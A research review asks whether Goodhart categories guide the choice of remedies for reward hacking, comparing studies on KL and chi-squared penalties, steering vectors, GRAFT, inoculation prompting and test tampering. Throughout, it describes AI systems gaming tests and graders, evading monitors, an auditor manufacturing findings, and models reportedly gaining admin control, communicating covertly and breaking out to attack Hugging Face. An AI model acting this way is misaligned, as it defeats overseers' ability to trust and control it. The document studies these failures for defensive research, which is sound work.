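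The distinctions may not have come from the taxonomy. The same paper takes its central idea, that a reward should not change with irrelevant features, from work on causal invariance. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* takes its caution from earlier research on reinforcement learning. These established fields have their own reasons for separating noise, unfamiliar data and spurious correlation, and some of those reasons are older than Garrabrant's post. Method papers mostly cite work from those fields.

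Singha cites the taxonomy and separates two problems that resemble its categories, but credits the two ideas to other work. The first problem, which is close to extremal Goodhart, is uncertainty about situations the system has rarely seen. Singha estimates it by training several value estimators and measuring how much they disagree. The second, which is close to regressional Goodhart, is inconsistency among human annotators, estimated from the variance of their ratings. The distinction determines what the method measures, but the remedy for both problems is the same, which is to give the reward less weight.

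It is also easy to translate a paper into the four categories after the fact, because nearly every case of reward hacking involves some noise, some unfamiliar outputs or some feature that correlated with quality in the training data. A reader who looks for the categories will therefore find them even in papers written without them in mind. A match would be more convincing if, for example, a paper separated all four mechanisms and proposed a different remedy for each.

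### What published papers leave out

Counting category names in papers would miss some uses of the categories, however many papers were counted. Someone who learned the categories from the 2017 post may write "distribution shift" because reviewers know that term, or may meet a page limit by cutting the paragraph of motivation that named them. An engineer may also use the categories to discard a bad idea in a meeting, so the experiment is never run or written up.

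Still, some authors do say when a taxonomy shapes their method. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, divide reward hacking into six categories, none of them Garrabrant's, and build a separate detector for each. They look for a drop in the correlation between proxy reward and true reward to detect agents that optimize a poorly correlated proxy, and they use cryptographic checksums and system-call tracing to detect agents that modify their own reward processing. Swapping those two labels would mean running the wrong detector. Authors who only want to describe a problem also have alternatives to the Goodhart categories. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) mentions Goodhart's law but cites a different scheme, which divides faulty proxies into misweighting, ontological and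 scope errors.

The absence of the category names from method papers is therefore some evidence against routine use of the categories, but weak evidence about private reasoning. Interviews and internal design documents would be better evidence. An experiment would be better still, in which engineers read the same descriptions of failures and choose a remedy, but only half of the engineers receive an explanation of the four categories. If the two groups chose similar remedies, the categories would be making little difference, whatever terms the engineers later used in print.

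## What do researchers go by when they choose a remedy?

Researchers mostly go by things they can measure or try out. In each of three theories from 2024, the remedy depended on one quantity: how often the proxy makes enormous errors, how well it correlates with the goal in ordinary behavior, or the angle between the proxy and the goal. In experiments from 2026, researchers more often considered which features accompany known hacks, what drawbacks a remedy has, and whether a model could learn to evade it. Some of these considerations resemble a Goodhart category, but researchers can apply them without classifying the failure.

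### Does the proxy make rare but enormous errors?

The KL penalty is the usual protection against a faulty reward model. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that whether it works depends on the tail of the reward model's error. The tail is light if the chance of an error falls at least exponentially with its size, as in a normal distribution, and heavy if it falls more slowly. With a light tail, the best policy (the model's rule for choosing responses) gets ever better at the intended goal as developers weaken the penalty. With a heavy tail, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward without being any better than the original model.

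The reason is that KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of how much more likely a response becomes. If a response originally had probability q, raising its probability to p costs about p × log(p/q). Suppose that errors are independent of quality, and that the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³. A model could then exploit the tail in any of these ways:

| Error size t | Original chance of a larger error | New chance | Added reward, at least | KL divergence |
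|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 10 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a quintillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.03 |

The reward rises from row to row while the divergence falls. In the last row, 999 of 1,000 responses come from almost the same distribution as before, and the remaining one has average quality but an extremely high score. Even if the developer multiplied the divergence by 1,000 before subtracting it from the reward, the penalty would be only about 34 points. If the errors instead followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the divergence in the last row could raise the average error by only about 0.3.

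Ordinary sampling would never find a response that occurs once in a quintillion tries, so *Catastrophic Goodhart* adapts a method from research on adversarial attacks that searches for text that drives a model's output to an extreme. The open-source reward models it tested were consistent with light tails. But heavy tails are common in the real world, and according to the paper, future sources of reward could have them. A developer training a model on revenue, where a few cases can account for most of the total, would have reason to check the tail before relying on a KL penalty.

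Regressional Goodhart divides into two cases by how heavy the noise's tail is, as in Majka and El-Mhamdi's classes. Garrabrant's advice to keep choosing the option with the highest proxy value is sound when the tail is light, but when it is heavy, following the advice may bring no improvement.

Light-tailed errors do not guarantee safety either. Gold scores fall in overoptimization experiments, which should not happen if the errors of ordinary reward models are both light-tailed and independent of response quality. The most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, since a reward model can overrate bad responses in particular. A developer therefore has to find out how the errors depend on quality as well as how heavy their tail is.

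### From a correlation to a penalty

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) began by defining precisely when a proxy has been hacked, and derived a remedy from that definition. Hacking is hard to define. If a designer rewards the exact opposite of the goal, the outcome will get worse, but nobody would call the proxy hacked, because it was never a reasonable one. A mediocre result from optimization isn't clearly a sign of hacking either. An earlier definition called a proxy unhackable only if it was a multiple of the true reward, which hardly any real proxy is.

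Laidlaw and colleagues define both a reasonable proxy and reward hacking relative to a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving that serves as a reference. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the goal in the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy achieves the goal less well than the base policy does. In the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, the base policy represents the behavior that the designer had in mind when writing the reward, or the behavior that produced the data for learning it. In their traffic simulation, for example, a few autonomous cars help regulate a larger number of human drivers. The goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed, and the two are correlated as long as everyone drives normally.

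The correlation, r, determines how far the policy can safely move. Measure proxy and goal in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. One can then write

proxy = r × goal + √(1 − r²) × remainder

where the remainder is uncorrelated with the goal under the base policy. Optimization can raise the remainder instead of the goal, but only by moving away from the base policy. A quantity called the χ² (chi-squared) divergence limits how much. It averages the squared relative change in probability over the base policy, and the average remainder can rise by at most its square root. Therefore

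goal gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Suppose that training has raised the proxy by 1.5 standard deviations and that χ² is 4. The goal has then risen by at least 0.70 if r is 0.9, and by at least 0.38 if r is 0.8. If r is 0.6, the bound is negative, so the goal may have got worse. A designer can therefore allow more optimization with a good proxy than with a poor one, which needs a stronger penalty.

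The usual KL penalty has a similar purpose, and Laidlaw and colleagues see their theorem as a justification for it, but they recommend two changes. One is to use χ² instead of KL divergence. The heavy-tailed example shows why this could matter. Across the table's three rows, KL divergence falls from 1.06 to 0.03, but χ² rises from about ten thousand to a trillion, because χ² depends on the change in probability itself and not on its logarithm.

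The other change is to compare where the agent ends up as well as what it does. This comparison uses the occupancy measure, which is how often an agent is in each situation and takes each action there, with later steps counting less. A driver who steers one degree further left at every moment takes nearly normal actions but is soon off the road. A penalty on actions alone could be small here, while a penalty on occupancy would be large. In RLHF, if one treats a whole response as a single action, the two kinds of penalty are the same, so only the switch to χ² makes a difference.

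Laidlaw and colleagues tested the approach in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control, in RLHF and in a small grid world. In each case, the proxy correlated with the goal under the base policy. Unrestrained optimization broke the correlation and produced worse results on the goal than the base policy did. The occupancy penalty prevented this and still allowed improvement over the base policy. In some environments, they had difficulty tuning an action penalty to do both. The χ² version tended to be less sensitive to the strength of the penalty than the KL version, and often reached a higher goal value.

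The paper cites Manheim and Garrabrant among theoretical accounts of reward hacking, but its variable does not separate cases by their categories. The remainder can contain random noise, a preference for long answers or a relation that fails in unfamiliar situations, and the same bound covers all of them. The designer needs an estimate of r, which requires knowing the goal value for at least a sample of ordinary behavior. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) later adopted this definition and optimizes for the worst case that a given correlation allows, so its designer also needs a value for the correlation rather than a Goodhart category.

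### When to stop

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) derives a stopping rule from geometry. It represents each policy as a point in space using its occupancy measure, which records how often the agent takes each action in each state. The points an agent can reach form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so the proxy and the goal each correspond to a fixed direction in the space. A good proxy points in nearly the same direction as the goal.

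Suppose the angle between the proxy's direction and the goal's is 40 degrees. While the agent moves straight toward higher proxy values, each unit of distance improves the goal by cos 40° = 0.77. Eventually it reaches a face of the solid and has to slide along it. If this turns its path 60 degrees away from the proxy's direction, the proxy still improves by 0.5 per unit. The goal's direction may now be between 20 and 100 degrees from the path. At 20 degrees the goal improves faster than before, but at 100 degrees it falls by 0.17 per unit while the proxy keeps rising.

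The remedy is to stop before the path turns by more than 90 degrees minus the angle between proxy and goal, here 50 degrees. Up to that point the goal can't fall, whichever way the path turns. Karwowski and colleagues prove that such a rule avoids the Goodhart effect if the designer knows an upper limit on the angle. The rule is cautious, so in the example it stops the agent at the 60-degree turn even if that turn brings it closer to the goal.

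Of the three theories, this one comes closest to a Goodhart category. Karwowski and colleagues describe much the same event as Garrabrant's extremal example of points inside a circle, and they recommend the same remedy, limiting optimization. They also specify where to stop, and the designer needs the angle to find that point. An engineer who knew only that the failure was extremal would not know whether to stop at a turn of 10 degrees or 80.

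Judging by recent work on language models, the stopping rule has been less influential than the diagnosis. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, an October 2026 study of coding agents, cites Karwowski and colleagues for the point that most proxies can be hacked, but uses a different kind of remedy. Nobody knows the angle between a language model's reward and what its users want, so it is hard to see how a developer would apply the stopping rule.

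### Finding the features behind a hack

In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) justify their method on the grounds that developers can't see which features of a response earn a high score, a reason that has little to do with any of the quantities above. They argue that reward hacking is "mostly amplified by the opacity of RLHF". Because of this opacity, they say, developers fall back on general restraints such as a KL penalty, or on corrections for one known bias such as length. Their method instead reconstructs what the model learned to pursue and removes only the faulty parts.

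One method starts with responses from a model before and after RLHF. A new network receives one response from the RLHF model and four from the original, and learns to score the RLHF model's response highest. Its scores estimate the reward that RLHF instilled. In tests with five known reward models, the estimated and true rewards agreed on 84 to 88 percent of comparisons between responses.

Next, they use a sparse autoencoder to break each score into contributions from separate features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that describes another network's internal activity as a combination of a few recognizable patterns. They need perhaps 100 to 500 examples of known hacks to find the faulty features. They flag a feature if its contribution to the score on these examples is at least two standard deviations above its usual contribution. For example, a feature that usually adds 0.5, with a standard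 deviation of 0.2, is three standard deviations above normal if it adds 1.1 on the hacked examples. In a model biased toward long answers, they flagged 22 features, including needless restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists.

Beigi and colleagues then compare four repairs. In three of them, they retrain the model on a reward that ignores the flagged features, subtracts them, or caps their total contribution. In the fourth, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and they fine-tune it on the best answers that don't rely on the flagged features. The table lists these repairs alongside older remedies.

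| Remedy | Gold score | Proxy score minus gold score | Harmless requests refused | Win rate at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% | 50.0% |
| KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 18.2% | 54.8% |
| Length penalty | 3.85 | 1.32 | 16.8% | 56.2% |
| Ignore flagged features | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% | 63.5% |
| Subtract flagged features | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% | 67.2% |
| Cap flagged features | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% | 68.5% |
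| Fine-tune on clean answers | 4.12 | 0.71 | 11.5% | 71.8% |

All four repairs did better than the older remedies on each of these measures. Beigi and colleagues describe a consistent ranking with fine-tuning last, but fine-tuning had the best win rate against answers of equal length. They recommend it partly because it brings about 80 percent of the gains with half the compute. The cap adjusts itself during training, so developers don't have to find the right strength for a penalty by hand. An engineer would choose among the four for these reasons, which apply equally to a bias toward length and to excessive refusals.

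Beigi and colleagues say that the length penalty applies only to verbosity, yet refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4 to 16.8 percent with it, a larger drop than with the KL penalty. A researcher who had put verbosity and over-refusal in different categories might never have tried the length penalty on refusals.

The method resembles a remedy for causal Goodhart, but it doesn't test causation. It would also flag a feature that improves answers if that feature happened to be unusually strong in the hacked examples, and the repair would then remove something useful. The method also needs examples of the hack, so the developer must already know roughly what the hack looks like, a limit the paper acknowledges. And the repair comes after RLHF has finished, when the developer has already paid to train a flawed model.

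### Four interventions on a coding agent

In their October 2026 study of coding agents, Austin Meek and colleagues chose remedies largely for their low cost. They argue that intervening while a model runs works only if the behavior can be "cheaply detected and mitigated against", and they set out to show that reward hacking meets this condition. Retraining is expensive, and they consider it extremely difficult to design a perfect objective or to filter every hack out of the training data.

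They used Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on programming problems with corrupted tests. No correct program can pass these tests, so an agent that passes has cheated, for example by writing the expected answers into its code. Without any remedy, the agent cheated on 27 percent of the problems, and it solved 75 percent of them when they had their original tests.

The simplest intervention, adding a list of principles against reward hacking to the prompt, cut cheating to 2 percent. The other three change the model's internal activity with a steering vector, a direction in the space of its activations that researchers can strengthen or weaken. Meek and colleagues derived one kind of vector from sentences in which the agent decided to cheat or declined to, and another from sentences in which it referred to the list of principles. They made the third kind by directly optimizing a vector to make honest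 continuations more likely. The best of these optimized vectors eliminated cheating in the test and raised the share of ordinary problems solved to 82 percent.

The first kind of vector contrasts sentences about cheating with sentences about declining to cheat. These sentences have a good deal in common, since both tend to come at the end of the agent's reasoning, just before it acts. Taking the difference between them removes this shared part. A vector that contrasted cheating with ordinary reasoning would have partly detected that the agent was about to act.

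Meek and colleagues also chose how to apply the vectors based on the agent's activity along the cheating direction. Shortly before a hack, this activity spiked sharply rather than rising steadily, so they tried a cap, which leaves activity below a threshold unchanged and lowers anything above it to the threshold. With a threshold of 5, a reading of 4 stays at 4 and a reading of 8 becomes 5, whereas adding a fixed amount would change both. The cap reduced cheating to 3 percent or less without a significant loss of ability, though adding the optimized vector gave the best result.

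A list of principles does nearly as well as steering activations, but researchers may still have reason to steer because instructions may be unreliable. Meek and colleagues expect instructions to lose their effect in long sessions, when software compresses the earlier text or many agents receive conflicting orders, and think hostile prompts may undo most of the benefit. METR's tests from 2025, which MIRI reproduces, also suggest that instructions are unreliable. A model cheated in 80 percent of attempts on a task. Asking it not to reward hack lowered this to 70 percent, and asking it to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended raised it to 95 percent. The models and tasks differ, so the figures don't show that a long list of principles works better than a short request.

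The vectors also worked outside programming. After the researchers adjusted the thresholds on 91 written questions and trained new optimized vectors for that setting, the vectors greatly reduced cheating on 309 other questions. When the model wrote short stories in which a character faced an awkward question, steering it toward the cheating direction made the characters lie more often, and steering it away made them somewhat more honest. Still, the main results come from one model and one set of programming problems, and another language model supplied the labels.

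It is hard to say what Meek and colleagues would have done differently if they had classified the cheating by Goodhart category. An agent that writes the expected answers into its code raises the measure without solving the problem. This is causal Goodhart, though some would call it adversarial. The cap depends on when the internal signal appears, and the preference for steering over instructions depends on how long each will keep working.

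### Changing what the model learns from a hack

As one precaution, the steering study never makes the detector part of the training reward. This avoids the danger METR warned of, hacking that a monitor can't detect. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) base their method in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* on this concern. They point to experiments in which models learned hacks too subtle for a judge to notice, or tricked the judge by impersonating it.

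Their method, GRAFT, lets the model learn from a detected hack instead of penalizing it, but confines that learning to a designated set of parameters, which the developers delete after training. In their experiments this prevented hacks, including ones the monitor could not detect, while the model still learned the intended task. Presumably the undetected hacks relied on some of what the model had learned from the detected ones. Hu and colleagues have tried it only with small models and simple monitors.

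This reasoning is the closest recent practice comes to choosing a remedy by category. If a monitor's mistakes were just noise, penalizing the hacks it catches would be inefficient but harmless. Because training adapts to the monitor, the penalty can make things worse, as it can with adversarial Goodhart. But the argument doesn't require the model to have a goal of its own, since even a model without goals would drift toward undetected hacks, which still earn reward. Hu and colleagues need to know only whether training can exploit the monitor's errors.

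Inoculation prompting leaves the hack in place. As MIRI explains, developers instead tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. Anthropic had found that models which learned to reward hack also became much more prone to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behavior from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. If the prompt permits the hack, a model that exploits a faulty test is following instructions, so training doesn't reward it for disobeying them. Developers can also still see which of their tests are faulty.

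According to MIRI, inoculation prompting was more successful than training on human feedback, but nobody understands well why it works. Later research found gaps in its protection, and the researchers who proposed it recommend it only as one defense among several.

The Goodhart categories don't cover the effect of inoculation prompting. They describe how the relation between proxy and goal fails, and inoculation prompting doesn't change that relation. The model still submits a solution that gets the same score from the faulty test without helping the user. The prompt changes only whether the model learns to break rules elsewhere, so two hacks in the same category could differ in this respect because of one line in the prompt.

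### Replacing what failed

Sometimes researchers find a remedy by watching what goes wrong. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to audit other models for hidden bad behavior. They first rewarded it for findings that seemed concerning, and then for correctly identifying a behavior they had planted. The auditor gamed both rewards by manufacturing alarming findings or describing conclusions it had not established.

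Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target and rewarded the better one. This reward was harder to game. They also had to include targets with nothing to find, because otherwise an auditor could always report a problem without losing anything. When half the targets have no problem, that strategy is wrong half the time. In their best setup, half of each batch was training of this kind. The auditor, a small Claude model, scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and almost never reported a problem in a target that had none.

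One could describe the manufactured findings as adversarial, causal or extremal. The two changes came from examining the specific exploits, much as Mittal and Gupta found their remedies by asking which assumption had failed.

MIRI's report on reward hacking, by Joseph Rogero, covers the available remedies more broadly. Garrabrant was at MIRI when he proposed the taxonomy, so if researchers routinely used its categories to choose remedies, this report would be a natural place to find them. But its section on mitigations doesn't name any of the four. Rogero discusses tests that are harder to exploit, monitoring of a model's written reasoning, penalties for suspicious activity and inoculation prompting, and he judges each by how well it has worked and how a more capable model might get around it.

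MIRI's main worry about closing loopholes is that agents look for the next one. When the team behind the Qwen models blocked certain actions on GitHub, agents tried other commands to get the same result. At OpenAI, models spent more than two months exploiting an internal software system, where they exchanged messages and eventually gained administrator control. After a crash in early July 2026, the company withdrew their access, repaired the vulnerabilities and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system, and shortly afterwards they broke out onto the internet and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. MIRI concludes that harder tests reduce reward hacking, but that developers usually can't prevent every form of it.

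Classifying this case as adversarial Goodhart would not have settled whether OpenAI should stop training, retrain from an earlier version or build a stronger barrier. It might have given the company a reason not to rely on repairs, but MIRI reaches the same warning from the record of what agents did after each repair.

### Measuring what training favors

The newest theoretical work returns to a measurable quantity, though not one that describes the proxy's errors. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 3, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits of a model become more common during reinforcement learning. The aim is to identify the training pressures behind misaligned traits, so that researchers can develop "principled interventions that address the root cause". The paper's summary describes the problem in terms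 of these pressures and uses none of the Goodhart categories. Van der Weij and colleagues complain that qualitative arguments dominate the discussion, and hope that measurements will let people test them.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), published a month earlier, shows how such a measurement can work. It borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology, in which the average level of a trait changes in proportion to its covariance with reproductive success. In training, reward takes the place of reproductive success. Suppose that half of a model's responses contain a disclaimer, and that training makes those responses 1.2 times as common and the others 0.8 times as common. The covariance is 0.1, and the share with a disclaimer rises by the same amount, from 50 to 60 percent. The result is the same whether the reward model scores responses higher because of their disclaimers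 or disclaimers merely tend to appear in responses that score higher for other reasons.

The paper demonstrates this with a small artificial policy whose reward depends only on a hidden quality. During training, a trait positively correlated with that quality spread and a negatively correlated one declined, although neither affected the reward. The equation closely matched both changes. A trait that appeared in no response could not spread, however strong the correlation would have been. OpenAI's goblins fit this pattern, since a habit can spread because it is correlated with whatever training rewards.

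The covariance has a practical advantage over a category because developers can calculate it from the responses and rewards of an ongoing training run. If it is high for an unwanted trait, they can change the reward or the mix of tasks and see whether it falls. The mix of tasks may matter a good deal, since van der Weij and colleagues' framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across all tasks, such as working out what the grader rewards.

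This last trait, reward seeking, is easily confused with reward hacking. Meinke, who also worked on the framework, separates the two in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026). The boat that circled for points was reward hacking, but it was not seeking reward, since it had no concept of a reward. A coding model is seeking reward without hacking it if it sees that it could cheat, reasons that a grader would probably catch it, and so solves the problem properly.

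A remedy can therefore look successful because it has turned one kind of model into the other. Stricter graders would lower the rate of cheating in the coding model, and a developer who tracked only that rate would be satisfied. The Goodhart categories would not help, because they sort failures and this model has not failed yet. To notice the problem, the developer would have to test what the model does when it believes the grader rewards something else, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3.

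## Would a taxonomy organized around remedies serve research better?

A taxonomy organized around remedies would probably help researchers choose which remedy to try first, but it could hide failures that have no known remedy. Researchers already compare remedies by cost, side effects and how easily a model could evade them, so such a taxonomy would suit the way they work. Several candidate taxonomies exist, and four tests help to judge them. Researchers should be able to assign a new case to a category, and different categories should call for different remedies. The taxonomy should also have room for failures without a known remedy, and it should still make sense after today's training methods are out of date.

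### Grouping remedies by what they act on

In their April 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues sort remedies by three forces that they think combine to produce reward hacking. Objective compression happens when developers reduce a rich goal to a simple score. Optimization amplification happens when training pushes the model toward behavior that the score gets wrong. In co-adaptation, the model and its evaluator keep adjusting to each other and may settle into shared blind spots.

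| Force | Aim of the remedies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Put more of the goal into the reward | Separate scores for separate qualities, rewards for single reasoning steps, written rubrics |
| Amplification | Limit how hard or how far training pushes | KL budgets, staying close to the evaluator's training data, capping high rewards, stopping at warning signs |
| Co-adaptation | Keep the evaluator up to date with the model | New preference labels on the model's latest outputs, training the evaluator against the model's exploits |

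Process reward models are one remedy for compression. They score each step of the reasoning as well as the answer, so an invalid step lowers the reward even when it leads to the right answer.

The groups overlap. Capping high rewards changes the proxy, yet it appears under amplification. One method appears in two groups because developers can use it both to filter irrelevant features out of a reward model and to detect overoptimization during training. Because the three forces work together, a researcher can't assign a particular failure to just one of them.

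Wang and colleagues also warn against relying on a single remedy. Reducing optimization pressure doesn't fix an unreliable reward, and a reshaped reward fails under very aggressive optimization, so they recommend both limiting the model's drift and reshaping the reward. Both remedies belong to the amplification group. Updating the evaluator isn't enough by itself either. Systems that generated all their own preference signals often failed to develop a reliable evaluator, so updating it also requires outside human preferences or a contest in which the evaluator learns to resist the model's exploits.

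The survey has a separate scheme for failures, with four levels based on what the model exploits. At the feature level, the model exaggerates surface traits such as length or politeness. At the representation level, it skips the real work, for example by guessing an answer and inventing the reasoning. At the evaluator level, it manipulates the judge, and at the environment level, it tampers with the tools, tests or logs around the task.

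Wang and colleagues connect the level of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users, to its remedy. They expect simple penalties to fix stock phrases of agreement but not deeper sycophancy, as when a model builds an argument for the user's view and leaves out the evidence against it. A remedy-based taxonomy should produce forecasts like this one. Researchers could test it by applying the same penalty to both kinds of sycophancy, though the survey doesn't report such a test.

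### Grouping failures by the repair they need

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behavior by AI systems. It divides reward hacking into two kinds because the fixes differ. Researchers generally have to change what they reward when the reward is flawed, and they usually have to change the environment when it has bugs or lacks constraints.

Experiments with combat in the game StarCraft II revealed one flaw in the reward and another in the environment. Agents earned reward for damaging enemy units, some of which could regenerate their shields, so the agents let the shields recover and attacked again instead of destroying the units. In the other case, agents left the area that the researchers' software controlled, and the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them. The researchers fixed this by changing how the environment's boundary worked.

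Dharna and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between their categories is fuzzy. In a game of hide-and-seek without walls around the arena, the hiders picked up a barrier and ran away with it forever. The researchers added outer walls and a penalty for leaving, so the case could have gone in either group. Dharna and colleagues write that they would have filed it under flawed rewards if the repair had been the penalty. The category therefore depends on the repair, and a researcher who hasn't chosen a repair can't use the category to choose one.

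Other repairs fit the division poorly. A robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. This case is in the reward group because human judges supplied the reward, but the researchers kept the judges and added visual cues to help them see depth. In Minecraft, an agent found a glitch that made an item appear in its inventory without being crafted, and the reward function counted the item. The agent didn't exploit the glitch when training started from a version of the model that had specialized in the first few minutes of human play, a change that affected neither the reward nor the environment.

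Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* groups risks by mitigation more deliberately. It covers harms severe enough to affect humanity as a whole, so its subject is broader than Goodhart's law. Its four risk areas are misuse by a person, misalignment of the AI system, mistakes, and structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organizations or systems.

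The areas differ mainly in who, if anyone, means harm. Suppose an AI system running a power grid burns out a line. If it didn't know the line needed maintenance, it made a mistake, and DeepMind's researchers would rely on ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual deployment. If it knew its developers didn't want the line burned out and did it anyway, it is misaligned. The developers then need better oversight during training, and they should restrict and monitor the system as if it were an untrusted employee.

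DeepMind's researchers say this is "not a categorization", because the areas overlap and don't cover everything. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights. In such cases they would mostly combine the mitigations for both areas, but they leave open whether some combinations need mitigations of their own.

### A coding agent that rewrites its tests

Suppose a company trains an agent to repair software and rewards it when the software passes its unit tests. The agent learns to edit the tests so that they always pass.

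In the four-way taxonomy this looks like causal Goodhart, since editing the tests raises the proxy without improving the software. Garrabrant's advice for that category is to choose among existing options instead of intervening. The company could stop training, have the original agent make many attempts, and keep one that passes. This fails if the original agent sometimes edits tests too. If 1 attempt in 100 does so, 50 attempts at a problem the agent can't solve honestly have a 39 percent chance of including a fake pass, which the company would select. Krakovna and Kumar's remedy for tampering is more useful. An overseer could approve or reject each edit, and the agent would earn its reward from the approval instead of from the tests.

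One could also call the failure adversarial, because the agent exploits the proxy for its own ends. Garrabrant's suggestion to keep the proxy secret then leads to a good repair, a hidden copy of the tests that the agent can't reach. If the company called the failure extremal, it would limit optimization. It would therefore have three different plans, and would have to agree on a category before choosing a plan.

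Rewriting tests has a clear place in Wang and colleagues' four levels, because they give it as an example of environment-level exploitation. But they also describe this level as the extreme of optimization amplification, and a researcher who looked up the remedies for amplification would find KL budgets, reward caps and early stopping, none of which protects the tests.

A KL penalty is a bad place to start, as a calculation shows. Ideal training with a penalty of strength β multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(reward / β). Suppose a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, and on ordinary problems the original agent passes honestly in 10 percent of attempts and fakes a pass in 0.1 percent. On very hard problems, it never passes honestly but still fakes a pass in 0.1 percent of attempts.

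| | Ordinary problems: honest passes | Ordinary problems: fake passes | Hard problems: fake passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Weak penalty (β = 0.1) | 99% | 1.0% | 96% |
| Strong penalty (β = 0.5) | 45% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

Honest and fake passes earn the same reward, so on ordinary problems honest passes remain 100 times as common as fake ones, whatever the penalty. The strong penalty suppresses fake passes on hard problems, but it also eliminates more than half of the honest passes on ordinary problems. Making the test files read-only would stop the agent from editing them, with almost no downside unless its job includes writing tests.

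Wang and colleagues recommend environments that agents can't tamper with, but as a direction for future research, outside their three groups of remedies. For agents, they also list rewards for individual tool calls, mathematical proofs that code is correct, and AI critics that watch the work as it happens. To detect tampering, they point to methods that examine an agent's whole course of action, including one that shows a language model several runs side by side. A researcher would find a suitable repair in the survey by starting from the level of the exploit, but probably not by starting from the force behind it.

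Using Dharna and colleagues' division, the company would probably call the environment flawed and protect the files. It could just as well repair the reward by penalizing edits to the tests. The division doesn't favor either repair, but METR's warning about penalties is a reason to protect the files.

Protecting the files would not be enough. The survey also describes agents that write the expected outputs into their programs, copy a reference solution or exploit gaps in their sandbox. Hidden tests with new inputs would catch hard-coded outputs, but not a copied solution, because it would work on the new inputs too. To prevent copying, the company would have to put the reference solution out of the agent's reach.

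### Do remedies match categories?

The strongest argument for a taxonomy of remedies is that researchers can test it. If it assigns one remedy to tampering and another to padding, they can try both remedies on both failures and see whether each works better on the failure it was assigned to. They can't run this test on a taxonomy that offers only explanations.

Shihab and colleagues had nearly everything they needed for this experiment. They had a separate detector for each of their six categories in simulated environments. For example, sudden jumps in reward or impossible scores suggest reward tampering, while unusual sequences of actions suggest that the agent's behavior has drifted from what its designers wanted. Experts labeled 2,156 training episodes and found hacking in 21.3 percent. Of those cases, 39.8 percent were specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies the reward as written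 but not as intended, and 31.2 percent were proxy optimization, in which it optimizes a measure that correlates poorly with the goal.

The categories were useful for detection. Removing the detector for specification gaming lowered the overall F1 score from 0.80 to 0.76. This score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hacks that are caught. But Shihab and colleagues reported the effect of each remedy on all hacking combined, not on each category.

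| Remedy | Reduction in hacking | Loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing the reward | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| Constraining behavior | 28.1% | 5.7% |
| Using several objectives | 41.3% | 6.8% |
| Adversarial training | 47.8% | 8.4% |
| Combined approach | 54.6% | 9.1% |

These totals don't show whether any remedy suits a particular category. A remedy that eliminated every case of proxy optimization and nothing else would reduce total hacking by about 31 percent, and so would one that eliminated 31 percent of the cases in every category. An engineer who knew which kind of hacking to expect would want to know how much a remedy reduces that kind.

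The combined result suggests that the remedies do not match the categories very closely. If the four remedies had acted independently, together they would have removed about 85 percent of the hacking. They actually removed only 7 points more than adversarial training alone, so they must largely have removed the same cases or interfered with one another.

The categories also overlap. For the roughly 13,000 episodes without expert labels, Shihab and colleagues counted an episode as hacking only if at least three of the six detectors flagged it. If the categories were separate, only one detector would flag a typical hack. In 18.3 percent of these episodes, only one or two detectors flagged anything, and the researchers found that such cases often didn't fit a single category.

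Shihab's group also developed Evaluator Stress Tests, which don't require classifying the hack first. Wang and colleagues describe the method as changing a response's formatting, separately damaging its meaning, and comparing how much each change moves the score. If the formatting change moves the score more, recent gains in the score probably come from gaming. The result also points to what needs repair, because it measures a fault in the evaluator instead of naming a kind of misbehavior.

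### What a list of remedies leaves out

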